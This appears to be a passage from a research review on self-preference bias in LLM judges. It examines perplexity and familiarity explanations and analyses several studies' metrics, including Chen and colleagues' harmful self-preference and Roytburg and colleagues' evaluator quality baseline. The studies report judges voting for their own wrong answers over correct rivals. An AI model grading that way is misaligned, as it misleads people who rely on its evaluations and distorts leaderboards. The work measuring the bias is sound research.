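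SummEval dates from 2021, two years before GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 can't have written any of its summaries. Stureborg and colleagues therefore proposed widening "self-enhancement bias" to "familiarity bias". Their data show that a judge's scores can rise with a text's predictability even when the judge didn't write it. But because the data include no text by the judge, they can't show how much of self-preference arises this way.

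The article columns show that GPT-4, unlike the experts, gave higher marks to summaries of predictable articles. This effect cancels out when a judge compares two summaries of the same article. Predictable articles probably also yield predictable summaries, so part of the slope in the second column may come from the articles, and that part could not favour a judge's own summary over a rival's.

The average perplexity of the summaries given a particular score also depends on how often the rater gives that score. If experts give most summaries a 5, the average for that group has to be close to the average for the whole collection, regardless of whether the experts prefer predictable text. A stricter rater gives fewer 5s, so the average for that group can be further from the overall average. Stureborg and colleagues report that the experts mostly gave 4 or 5 for factual consistency while GPT-4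 often gave low scores, so the two sets of averages are not directly comparable on that criterion at least.

### A causal estimate from search engines

None of these studies changed how predictable a text was and measured the effect on its score. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tried to do this with retrieval models, which score how relevant a document is to a search query. These models tend to rank a document higher after a language model has rewritten it, even when the meaning is the same. The researchers asked whether the lower perplexity of the rewritten version is the cause.

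In their first experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat rewrote human documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores. For ANCE, one of the retrieval models, the correlation between average perplexity and average relevance score across temperatures was stronger than −0.8 on each of three data sets. Human annotators found smaller differences in quality among the rewritten versions than between those versions and the originals. However, averaging removes the variation between documents, so perplexity might predict an individual document's score far less well.

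Small changes of meaning might still have crept in, so Wang and colleagues added a method from econometrics called two-stage least squares. It relies on an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Their instrument was the source of the document, human or rewritten. The first stage predicts perplexity from the source alone, and the second estimates how the relevance score changes with that prediction. With a single yes-or-no instrument and an intercept in both stages, the calculation comes down to a ratio:

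$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{mean score of rewrites} - \text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites} - \text{mean perplexity of originals}}$$

If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 on average and raises the score by 0.5, the estimate is −0.05 per unit of perplexity. Wang and colleagues made 18 such estimates, for six retrieval models on three data sets. Sixteen were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and ten of those were statistically significant. On the data set of scientific papers, only the estimate for RoBERTa was significant.

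The estimate assumes that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. But a rewrite may also be clearer or shorter, or use more common words that match the query better, and the estimated effect of perplexity includes any effect of these changes. When the researchers subtracted the estimated effect from the scores, they sometimes overcorrected. For ANCE on one data set, the correction turned a 21% relative advantage for the rewrites into a 35% relative advantage for the human originals.

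Wang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the effect exists. Retrieval models of this kind start as language models trained to fill in missing words, and developers then retrain them to match documents with queries. Under three simplifying assumptions, they prove that changes to a document's internal representation that lower the language-modelling error also raise its relevance score. The theory implies that models that are better at language modelling should also be better at retrieval, which held for every model they compared except Contriever.

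Little of this applies to LLM judges. A retrieval model turns a query and a document into lists of numbers and multiplies them. It follows no written criteria, gives no reasons, and wrote none of the documents. The theorem concerns a training objective that is not used for LLM judges.

The choice of instrument is another problem in applying this method to self-preference. The natural instrument would be whether the judge wrote the answer, but using it would mean assuming that authorship affects the verdict only through perplexity, which is the claim under test.

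### What remains at equal perplexity

If perplexity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own text and other models' text alike whenever the two were equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with judges that decide whether an answer meets a single criterion. They considered only criteria that an answer fails, and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passes answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

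The perplexity test covers nine open-weight judges from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss families. For each judge, the researchers sorted the outputs of all twelve models into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the combined ratio within each quarter. The table gives the result for the quarter with the lowest perplexity, where most of the judges' own outputs fell.

| Benchmark | What decides whether a criterion is met | Ratio among the most predictable outputs (95% interval) |
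|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Software tests | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | Majority vote of five models | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Automatic checks | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) |

Pombal and colleagues read this as evidence against the hypothesis that controlling for perplexity removes self-preference. The LiveCodeBench figure supports them, though much of it may come from one judge. Before the split, gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 5.97 on this benchmark, and none of the other eight judges exceeded 2.21. On HealthBench the excess is 3%, and the reference it is measured against is itself a panel of models. The IFEval result fits the familiarity account instead. All nine judges had ratios between 1.03 and 1.30 before the split, but the combined ratio among the most predictable outputs is no longer above 1.

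Matching texts by quarter is also coarse. A judge's own outputs make up one twelfth of all the texts, so if nearly all of them fall in the most predictable quarter, they fill about a third of it, and they may well be the most predictable third. They would then still be more familiar to the judge than the rest of that quarter, which could account for an excess of 3% and for some of the 48%.

The ratios are erratic outside that quarter. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.63 (interval 0 to 44) in the third quarter and 0 in the fourth. Pombal and colleagues call the upper quarters unreliable because the judges' own outputs rarely appear there.

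They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split the judge's own outputs by its answer. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge claimed and 0.72 for those it did not on LiveCodeBench, 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval, where the intervals overlap. Judges could be favouring outputs because they recognise them as their own. But a judge may also claim code because it looks correct and pass it for the same reason, in which case recognition doesn't affect the verdict. It may also claim code because the code is predictable. The splits by perplexity and by recognition are separate analyses, so they can't show whether recognition matters among outputs of equal perplexity.

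Comparing answers in different languages also tests how much perplexity explains, although it does not test self-preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from MMMLU, a multiple-choice test professionally translated into 14 languages. When only one answer was in English, most judges leaned towards it despite instructions to ignore language, at least when the question was also in English. The researchers then tested whether this was only a preference for low perplexity.

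A bare answer from a test can have high perplexity merely because the judge would have phrased it differently. They therefore collected the judge's natural reply to the question, had GPT-4.1 insert the test's answer into that reply, and computed perplexity only over the words that carry the answer. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of its preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which means a straight-line relationship explains about 9% to 16% of the variation.

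At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when its competitor was in Chinese than when both were in English. To measure such effects, Zhou and colleagues compared a regression on perplexity alone with one that has an extra term for each language:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\mathrm{ppl} + \sum_{n}\gamma_n\,\mathbb{1}(l=n)$$

Here y is the judge's preference for the first answer, Δppl is the difference in log-perplexity, and γₙ is the additional effect of language n. The language terms added most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

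Noise in the measurements probably exaggerates this result. Zhou and colleagues note that they could not check GPT-4.1's insertions by hand, and that errors in measuring perplexity make perplexity look less important and language more important. If half the variation in measured perplexity were noise, an observed correlation of −0.35 would correspond to a true one of about −0.49, and the share of variance explained would double from 12% to 24%.

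Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because models often split words from less common languages into more tokens. A word with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100 if it is one token, but about 3.2 per token if it is split into four with the same total probability. In a regression, this error in measuring familiarity may then appear as an effect of language.

The study shows that judges have preferences that perplexity does not capture. Even with perfect measurement, it could not show whether self-preference is one of them, because the judges had written none of the answers.

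*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* addresses the familiarity account in its first experiment, where judges evaluated selections that models had made, so writing style could not reveal which model had made them. Each judge had a distinctive pattern of selection, and the paper argues that each should therefore have found its own selections the most familiar. Self-preference was nevertheless not significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the judge's severity. The argument also assumes that a judge assigns higher probability to the wording of the items it selected, which a distinctive pattern of choice does not guarantee.

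### Quality, belief and authorship

Correct answers are often predictable. When asked for 17 × 24, a model that can multiply might give "408" a probability of 0.95 and "418" a probability of 0.001. The correct answer then has lower perplexity, and a competent judge chooses it because it is correct. Across many such questions, the judge will choose higher-perplexity answers less often, even if it has no preference for familiar text. Quality is a confounder here because it causes both the low perplexity and the judge's vote.

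Human votes remove this confounder only where people notice factual errors, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study tended to miss them. A judge that detects such an error and also assigns the false statement a low probability will appear to favour predictable text more than people do.

The same reasoning applies when the judge is mistaken. If it computes 17 × 24 as 418, it will write 418, assign low perplexity to a rival's answer of 418, and favour both answers. "Judge error" and "familiarity" describe the same fact here, that the model gives a false answer a high probability. The two can be distinguished only in wording that makes no claim, such as an opening "Sure" or the name of a variable.

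To reduce self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues suggest using a panel of judges and giving each one less weight on samples to which it assigns low perplexity. This removes bias if low perplexity reflects a preference for certain phrasing, but if it reflects knowledge, the rule discounts judges on the questions they are best equipped to assess.

Small samples add to the uncertainty about authorship. A judge usually finds its own text predictable, so few pairs include text of its own that it finds unpredictable. If a bin contains only 20 such pairs and the judge chooses its own answer in half of them, the standard error is 11 points, so even a 20-point difference from the rate for other models' text could be chance. Similar curves for the judge's own text and other models' text in this region are therefore weak evidence that authorship has no effect.

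The largest problem is with controlling for perplexity at all. A judge's own text has low perplexity partly because the judge wrote it. If low perplexity then wins votes, perplexity is a mediator, meaning that authorship affects the verdict through it, and holding it constant removes that part of the effect.

Suppose a judge chooses its own answers 65% of the time and equally good answers by other models 50% of the time. Among answers of equal perplexity, the figures might be 53% and 50%. The total effect of authorship is then 15 percentage points, of which 12 pass through perplexity and three do not. Someone who runs a leaderboard needs the 15-point figure, because it is the advantage the judge gains, while someone who wants to know whether the judge responds to anything beyond predictability needs the three-point figure. Reporting only the three points, as "self-preference after controlling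 for perplexity", would understate the unfairness by a factor of five.

A judge that shows no self-preference at equal perplexity could still favour text it identifies as its own. It might identify its own text by predictability and score it higher for that reason. It would then also misidentify other models' predictable text as its own and score that higher too, producing the same coinciding curves that Wataoka and colleagues observed. Their data can't distinguish a judge that favours predictable text from one that favours text it identifies as its own.

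Controlling for perplexity can also create a false difference. A judge's own answers are normally predictable to it, so one with high perplexity is probably unusual, and perhaps visibly faulty. A rival's answer with the same perplexity may be ordinary for that rival. Matching answers on perplexity can therefore compare the judge's unusual answers with its rivals' ordinary ones, which understates the judge's self-preference. This may be why the ratios Pombal and colleagues report on HealthBench drop to 0.23 and 0.17 in the two least predictable quarters, though the small number of the judges' own outputs there could also be responsible.

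### A design that would separate them

An experiment could avoid these problems by varying authorship and perplexity independently and comparing only answers with the same gold label. Programming tasks suit this well because tests can confirm that all the programs pass, or that they all fail in the same places. Each task would need both low-perplexity and high-perplexity answers from the judge and from another author.

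| | Predictable to the judge | Unpredictable to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the judge | Its usual answer | An answer it wrote at a high temperature or under instructions to use an unusual style |
| Written by another model | The most predictable of many answers by a rival, or an answer by a model trained on the judge's output | A typical answer by a model with a very different style |

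A judge that responds only to familiarity would favour both answers in the left column equally. A judge that responds to authorship through some other cue would favour the upper answer in each column. A judge that recognises its own text by its predictability would also favour both left-column answers equally. To distinguish it from the first judge, the experimenter would also have to ask it who wrote each answer, and change the author's name while keeping the text fixed.

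High temperatures and odd instructions can make an answer worse in ways that the tests miss. To control for this, the experimenter could add a second judge and look for pairs in which answer A is more predictable to one judge and answer B is more predictable to the other. Neither judge should have written either answer. Both judges compare the same two texts, so any difference in quality is the same for both. If each judge tends to choose the answer that is more predictable to it, quality cannot explain their disagreement.

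Differences of belief could still confound the result, because each judge may consider a different answer correct. Researchers could reduce that risk by using only programs that all pass their tests, or by computing perplexity separately for the words that state the answer and for the surrounding prose. A more direct approach would be to briefly train a copy of the judge on a rival's writing about unrelated subjects. This should make the rival's phrasing more predictable to the copy without teaching it anything about the questions in the test. If the copy then votes for the rival more often than the original judge does on the same answers, familiarity is the likely cause.

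All of these designs require a judge that reports probabilities for any text supplied to it, so they are easier to run on models with openly available weights. For GPT-4, the experimenter would need OpenAI's help or a substitute such as text-davinci-003, which may assign different probabilities to the same text.

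## Tests on questions with checkable answers

Human voters may reward a confident tone or overlook a factual error, so Chen and colleagues measured self-preference on three benchmarks where a program can decide whether an answer is correct. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test mentioned earlier, and MBPP+ asks for short Python functions. The researchers compared final answers with an answer key for MATH500 and a random sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, and ran the Python functions against tests.

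### Eleven judges and seven fixed opponents

The judges were five Qwen2.5 models (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B), four Llama 3 models (3.2-3B, 3.1-8B, 3.1-70B and 3.3-70B) and two Gemma 2 models (9B and 27B), all released in 2024. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Several earlier studies drew judges and opponents from a single pool. Because no model is its own opponent, a strong judge in such a pool faces weaker opponents than a weak judge does, which makes their self-win rates hard to compare.

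The judge saw the question and two unattributed answers, and replied with one letter for the first answer, the second or a tie, without reasoning first. The researchers asked which answer was better in quality for mathematics and MMLU, and which function was more accurate for code. They scored judges on correctness, which is narrower than the quality they asked about on the first two benchmarks.

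### The four measures

Most of the analysis concerns decisive pairs, meaning pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. If the judge declares no ties, every decisive pair falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct, other wrong | a = 72 | b = 8 | 80 |
| Own answer wrong, other correct | c = 14 | d = 6 | 20 |
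| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The self-preference ratio is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer. Judge accuracy is the share of decisive pairs in which it picks the correct one:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{a+c}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{86}{100} = 86\%$$

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d} = \frac{78}{100} = 78\%$$

On the real benchmarks the self-preference ratio also covers pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. The other two measures divide the judge's votes for itself into deserved and undeserved ones, but with different denominators:

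$$\text{legitimate self-preference ratio} = \frac{a}{a+c} = \frac{72}{86} \approx 84\%$$

$$\text{harmful self-preference propensity} = \frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{14}{20} = 70\%$$

The legitimate ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were correct. The harmful propensity is the share of the judge's own wrong answers that it also voted for. Both can be high at once, since they need not add up to 100%. When there are no ties, the harmful propensity also determines one of the two rates compared in the equal-opportunity metric that Wataoka and colleagues used. This judge picks its own answer in 90% of the pairs where that answer is correct and the other answer in 30% of the pairs where the other is correct, so it would score 0.60, the difference between the two rates.

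### Results

The table gives each judge's average over the seven opponents, in per cent. The first four columns of figures are for MATH500.

| Judge | Self-preference ratio | Judge accuracy | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity | Harmful, MMLU | Harmful, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 66.9 | 76.1 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
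| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.6 | 78.2 | 90.5 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3 | 82.2 | 96.6 | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0 | 66.8 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7 | 54.1 | 84.0 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.9 | 73.8 | 95.2 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
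| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.3 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2 | 92.4 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations between task accuracy and judging accuracy of 0.708 to 0.899 across the three benchmarks. Task accuracy correlated just as strongly with the self-preference ratio, from 0.771 to 0.817. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 11 judges. A correlation of 0.8 among 11 independent models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.95, and models from the same family are not independent.

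The strongest judges' votes for themselves were mostly deserved. On MATH500, the legitimate ratio was between 95% and 98% for Llama-3.3-70B and the three largest Qwen models. It was lower on the other benchmarks, at 84% on MMLU and 85% on MBPP+ for Qwen2.5-72B. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

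Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models show more harmful self-preference when they do err. The table supports this for the Qwen models on mathematics and for the Llama models on MMLU. The pattern is weak on code, where Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same harmful propensity as Llama-3.2-3B, and the larger Gemma model scored slightly below the smaller one.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Against Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B has a legitimate ratio of 100% and a harmful propensity of 100%. But whenever a judge chooses its own wrong answer, its legitimate ratio should fall below 100%. The two measures must rest on different sets of verdicts, perhaps because the researchers treated ties differently. Ties might also explain how Qwen2.5-3B could pick its own answer in under 2% of all MATH500 pairs and still have a harmful propensity of 57.5%. The broad pattern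 among the large models probably still holds, but the small models' figures deserve little weight.

### How self-preference can be mostly deserved and still harmful

A strong model is seldom wrong where a weaker one is right, so it can prefer its own answer nearly every time and still nearly always judge correctly. Suppose a weak model is wrong in 60 of 100 decisive pairs and prefers its own answer in half of those 60. Its harmful propensity is 50%, and it gives itself 30 undeserved wins. A strong model that is wrong in five pairs and prefers its own answer in four of them has a higher harmful propensity, 80%, but gives itself only four undeserved wins.

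The strong judge is the better choice for ranking models by total wins, but it has a worse harmful propensity, which is the figure that matters when the goal is for a model to catch its own mistakes.

Two of the measures improve with a model's accuracy even if it judges exactly as before. Let q be the share of decisive pairs in which the judge's own answer is correct, let g be the rate at which it picks its own answer in those pairs, and let h be its harmful propensity. Then

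$$\text{legitimate ratio} = \frac{q\,g}{q\,g + (1-q)\,h}$$

The table keeps g at 90% and h at 70%, as in the invented example, and changes only q.

| Own answer correct in | Self-preference ratio | Judge accuracy | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 decisive pairs | 80% | 60% | 56% | 70% |
| 80 of 100 | 86% | 78% | 84% | 70% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% | 87% | 96% | 70% |

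The judge in the last row writes more right answers than the judge in the first, but it is no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. A judge can therefore have a legitimate ratio of 96% and still prefer its own answer in most of the cases where that answer is wrong, so a rise from 56% to 96% is not by itself evidence of fairer judging.

The same arithmetic affects the finding that models that answer questions well also judge answers well. A judge that always picked its own answer, without reading either, would have an accuracy of q. If the opponent gets half the questions right and the two models' errors are independent, q equals the judge's accuracy on the task. Across a set of such judges, task accuracy and judge accuracy would therefore be perfectly correlated.

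On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's harmful propensity was 100% against five of its seven opponents, and its judge accuracy against those five was between 92.4% and 98.8%. If both measures rest on the same verdicts, it never chose the answer of any of these five when they were right and it was wrong, so always choosing its own answer would have been at least as accurate. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, it chose the opponent's correct answer in about half of such cases. It therefore had some ability to recognise its errors, but its high average accuracy is poor evidence of that ability.

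The correlation is still useful to someone who needs correct verdicts, because a strong judge gives more of them, whatever the reason, provided that the weaker answers come from weaker models. The benefit disappears when the rivals are equally strong. Against GPT-4o, the legitimate ratio of Qwen2.5-72B was 87% on MATH500 but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+, so on the last two more than half of its decisive votes for itself were undeserved. It cast few of these votes on MMLU, picking its own answer over GPT-4o's in 4.3% of all pairs, compared with 79.8% against Mistral-7B.

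### The opponent matters

Harmful propensity is how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other model's is right. On MMLU, for nine of the eleven judges, it was lowest against GPT-4o, at 11% to 31%, and highest against Llama-3.2-1B, at 88% to 100%.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions are one possible explanation for the harmful self-preference. Chen and colleagues told the models to make their best guess when they could not determine the answer, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. When Llama-3.2-1B is right and a 70B model is wrong, the small model may well have reached the correct letter by luck after muddled reasoning. A judge asked about quality could prefer a careful argument that ends in the wrong letter. Under the answer key, this counts as harmful self-preference, but many human readers might choose the same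 answer.

GPT-4o's correct answers more often come with a sound explanation, which could persuade the judge of its own mistake. The judges may also have responded to polish rather than substance, which would produce the same difference. A general preference for their own work could still affect their judgements, but it can't alone explain the gap between the two opponents.

The choice of opponents also affects the headline figure of 86%, because it is an unweighted average of seven percentages, one for each opponent. A strong opponent is right on more of the questions the judge gets wrong, so many more of these pairs probably came from GPT-4o than from Llama-3.2-1B. Suppose 30 pairs came from GPT-4o, ten from Mistral-Small and two from each of the other five opponents. At the published rates of 53%, 50% and 100% respectively, the judge would have chosen its own answer in 31 of 50 pairs, or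 62%, but the average over opponents would still be 86%.

### A shrinking set of errors

Researchers can measure harmful propensity only on questions that the judge got wrong and its opponent got right, and better judges leave fewer of these. If a judge has five such questions and prefers its own answer on all of them, its harmful propensity is 100%, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%. Some of the study's erratic figures seem to come from small samples. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B had a harmful propensity of 100% against Gemma-2-2B and 17% against Llama-3.2-1B, though both opponents are small, weak models. Newer models that solve almost every MATH500 problem would leave almost no usable questions, so researchers would have to find harder ones.

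Larger models also fail on different kinds of problems. A 3B model fails many problems that a 72B model finds easy, including some where it would notice its mistake if shown the correct solution. The 72B model mostly fails on hard problems, where its judgment is also likely to be poor. The two models' propensities are therefore measured on different questions as well as with different judges. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models fail would remove the difference in questions.

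Errors in the answer key also matter more when a model has few counted errors. Suppose the key marks a strong model wrong and its opponent right in 20 pairs, but the key is mistaken in six of them. The judge rightly prefers its own answer in those six and wrongly prefers it in seven of the other 14. Its measured harmful propensity is 13 in 20, or 65%, while the true rate is 50%. Six such key errors would barely change the rate for a weaker model with 200 counted errors.

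None of these figures rules out plain judge error, which Roytburg and colleagues tested for directly. Chen and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict had lower harmful propensities, as one would expect if some votes were such errors.

### From mathematics to essays

People mostly use LLM judges where no answer key exists, so these results are more useful if they also hold there. Chen and colleagues give two arguments that they do. One is that the causes of self-preference lie in the model. If a judge favours familiar styles, or has biases from being trained to follow human preferences, those tendencies will affect its judgements whether or not the answers can be checked.

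This is plausible for style, but style may not be the main cause of the votes in this study. False beliefs, such as a miscalculated sum, may matter more. An essay on whether cities should ban cars may contain no comparable fact to get wrong, which would remove this source of harmful self-preference. But style could matter more in the essay, since no definite answer limits its influence. The rate measured on mathematics might therefore be too high or too low for essays.

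The other argument is that open-ended work often has checkable parts. Judging a persuasive essay includes checking whether its factual claims are true and the steps of its argument are consistent. If a judge overlooks false claims in its own answers to MMLU, there is good reason to expect it to overlook them in its own essays. But the argument doesn't show how the judge weighs tone, structure or originality, or how much a missed error would change its overall verdict.

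Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and report that their findings extend to such subjective questions. This is more direct evidence than either argument. But the gold labels are again human votes, and random errors in them can make a strong model's correct votes for itself look harmful. These errors could explain part of the agreement between the two settings.

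Even in mathematics, correctness is only part of quality. Two correct solutions may differ in clarity, and two wrong ones may differ in how close they came. An answer key can't rank either kind of pair, so the legitimate and harmful measures leave them out. The same is true of nearly all pairs of essays or answers to disputed questions. A judge that is fair when only one answer is correct could still favour its own answer when both are acceptable.

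Chen and colleagues advise testing how well a model performs a task before trusting it to judge that task, and sending each question to the model that is strongest in its field. In fields such as competition mathematics or advanced programming, where experts are scarce and expensive, they suggest concentrating human review on the kinds of task the judge is known to do badly. This advice works when a benchmark is similar enough to the real task to reveal the judge's weaknesses. It helps less when a judge is strong in its field but makes occasional mistakes, because its average accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong, and those are the answers it is most likely to defend.

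## Would the judge make the same mistake for another author?

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may not have noticed that the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues' measure of harmful propensity counts both cases. Roytburg and colleagues separated them by showing the judge another model's losing answer in place of its own. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, authorship did not cause the mistake.

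### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

Chen and colleagues reported that harmful self-preference falls when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. They compared judges that answered at once, the same judges writing out their reasoning step by step, and five models that DeepSeek had built on Llama and Qwen models and trained to reason at length. On MATH500 and MMLU, every judge's harmful propensity fell with step-by-step reasoning, and the DeepSeek models had the lowest rates. But the DeepSeek models are different judges, so their lower rates may be due to their training as well as their longer reasoning.

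A lower rate of harmful votes need not mean less favouritism. Suppose a judge votes for its own losing answers 60% of the time and for other models' losing answers 40% of the time, and reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 15%. The rate of harmful votes for itself has halved and the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 20 points to 15, but their ratio has risen from 1.5 to 2. Three studies of reasoning each used a different one of these measures.

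Roytburg and colleagues used the gap, called the surplus here, to retest five judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, and Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B) on the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had used. The table shows averages over the five judges, with votes in per cent and the surplus in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Votes for own losing answers, no reasoning | The same, with reasoning | Surplus, no reasoning | Surplus, with reasoning |
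|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | 56.3 | 60.2 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9 | 28.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Reasoning hardly changed how often the judges voted for their own losing answers. The surplus grew on mathematics, mostly because of the two smaller Qwen models, and shrank on the other two benchmarks. Roytburg and colleagues say that self-preference rose on MMLU, but in their figures only the uncorrected rate rose, while the surplus fell for all five judges. The runs with and without reasoning also did not cover the same examples. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B had 58 examples without reasoning and 591 with it.

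Pombal and colleagues used the ratio to compare levels of reasoning effort for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, and found that more effort did not reduce self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria, and all three intervals run from below 1 to above 2.5. Claude's ratio was 0.98 at the default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three effort levels, while its accuracy as a judge rose from 84% to 92%.

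Claude may still have given itself less undeserved credit. Its error rate halved, from 16% to 8%. If its false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs also halved, from 36.6% to 18.3%, the rate on its own outputs would be 1.56 times that, or 28.5%, down from 35.9%.

Reasoning can therefore improve a judge's verdicts without making it treat its own mistakes like anyone else's, and no study has shown that reasoning reliably makes a judge treat them alike. One conflict remains, because Chen and colleagues found fewer harmful votes for every model on two benchmarks, whereas the uncorrected rate in Roytburg and colleagues' retest fell in only seven of 15 cases. Different scoring may explain part of the conflict, since Chen and colleagues counted verdicts and Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities behind them. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.55 every time scores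 100% by the first method and 55% by the second.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues call their control the evaluator quality baseline. For a question x, let s(x, A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B, averaged over both orders. The judge's own answer is o_J and the rival's answer is o_R. A proxy answer o_K, written by a third model, qualifies if the gold label gives it the same result against the rival's answer as the judge's own. In the cases that matter here, both lose. The difference score for the question is

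$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R)$$

If several proxies qualify, the researchers average the judge's votes for them. The surplus is the mean of Δs over all the questions. A paired t-test then asks whether that mean is further above zero than chance would explain:

$$t = \frac{\overline{\Delta s}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta s)/N}}$$

Here is the calculation for four invented questions.

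| Question | Vote for own losing answer | Average vote for losing proxies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The mean difference is 0.15 and its standard error is 0.061, so t is 2.45. With four questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a t of at least 2.35, so this result just passes. Pairing matters because questions differ in difficulty. If a question confuses the judge no matter who answered it, both votes rise together and the difference stays the same.

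Roytburg and colleagues test only losing answers, and justify this by splitting the net bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, L the rate at which it votes for itself in those pairs, and I the rate at which it votes for itself in the others. Its total support for itself is Acc·L + (1 − Acc)·I. Subtracting Acc, the support it deserves, gives

$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\mathrm{Acc})\,I}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Acc}\,(1-L)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

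For the guessing judge from the first section, all 15 points of bias are unearned credit (0.30 × 0.50). For the judge that ignored the answers, the two parts are 21 points each and cancel out.

A judge might also favour itself when its answer is the better one, by recognising its own good answers more readily than equally good answers by others. Suppose its answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs. An advantage of ten percentage points on the ten losses would add one win to its total, while the same advantage on the other 90 pairs would add nine wins that an equally good model would not get. Favouritism on winning answers, which remains untested, could therefore affect a leaderboard more than favouritism on losing ones.

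### Four earlier studies, repeated

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the tests from four earlier studies, applying the baseline to 37,448 pairs. Chen and colleagues used checkable answers; *Beyond the Surface* (2025) covered general instructions, translation and truthfulness; Panickssery and colleagues used news summaries; and Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, except Llama 4 Scout, which was released in 2025.

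The main results cover 54 combinations of a judge and a data set, and four of them show the range. The proxies' rate is the judge's own rate minus the surplus.

| Judge and data set | Votes for own losing answers | Votes for losing proxies | Surplus | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
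| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

The surplus was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, and zero or negative in 21. It was negative for seven of the eleven judges on MATH500, but seven of eleven had a significant surplus on MMLU, although both benchmarks have an answer key.

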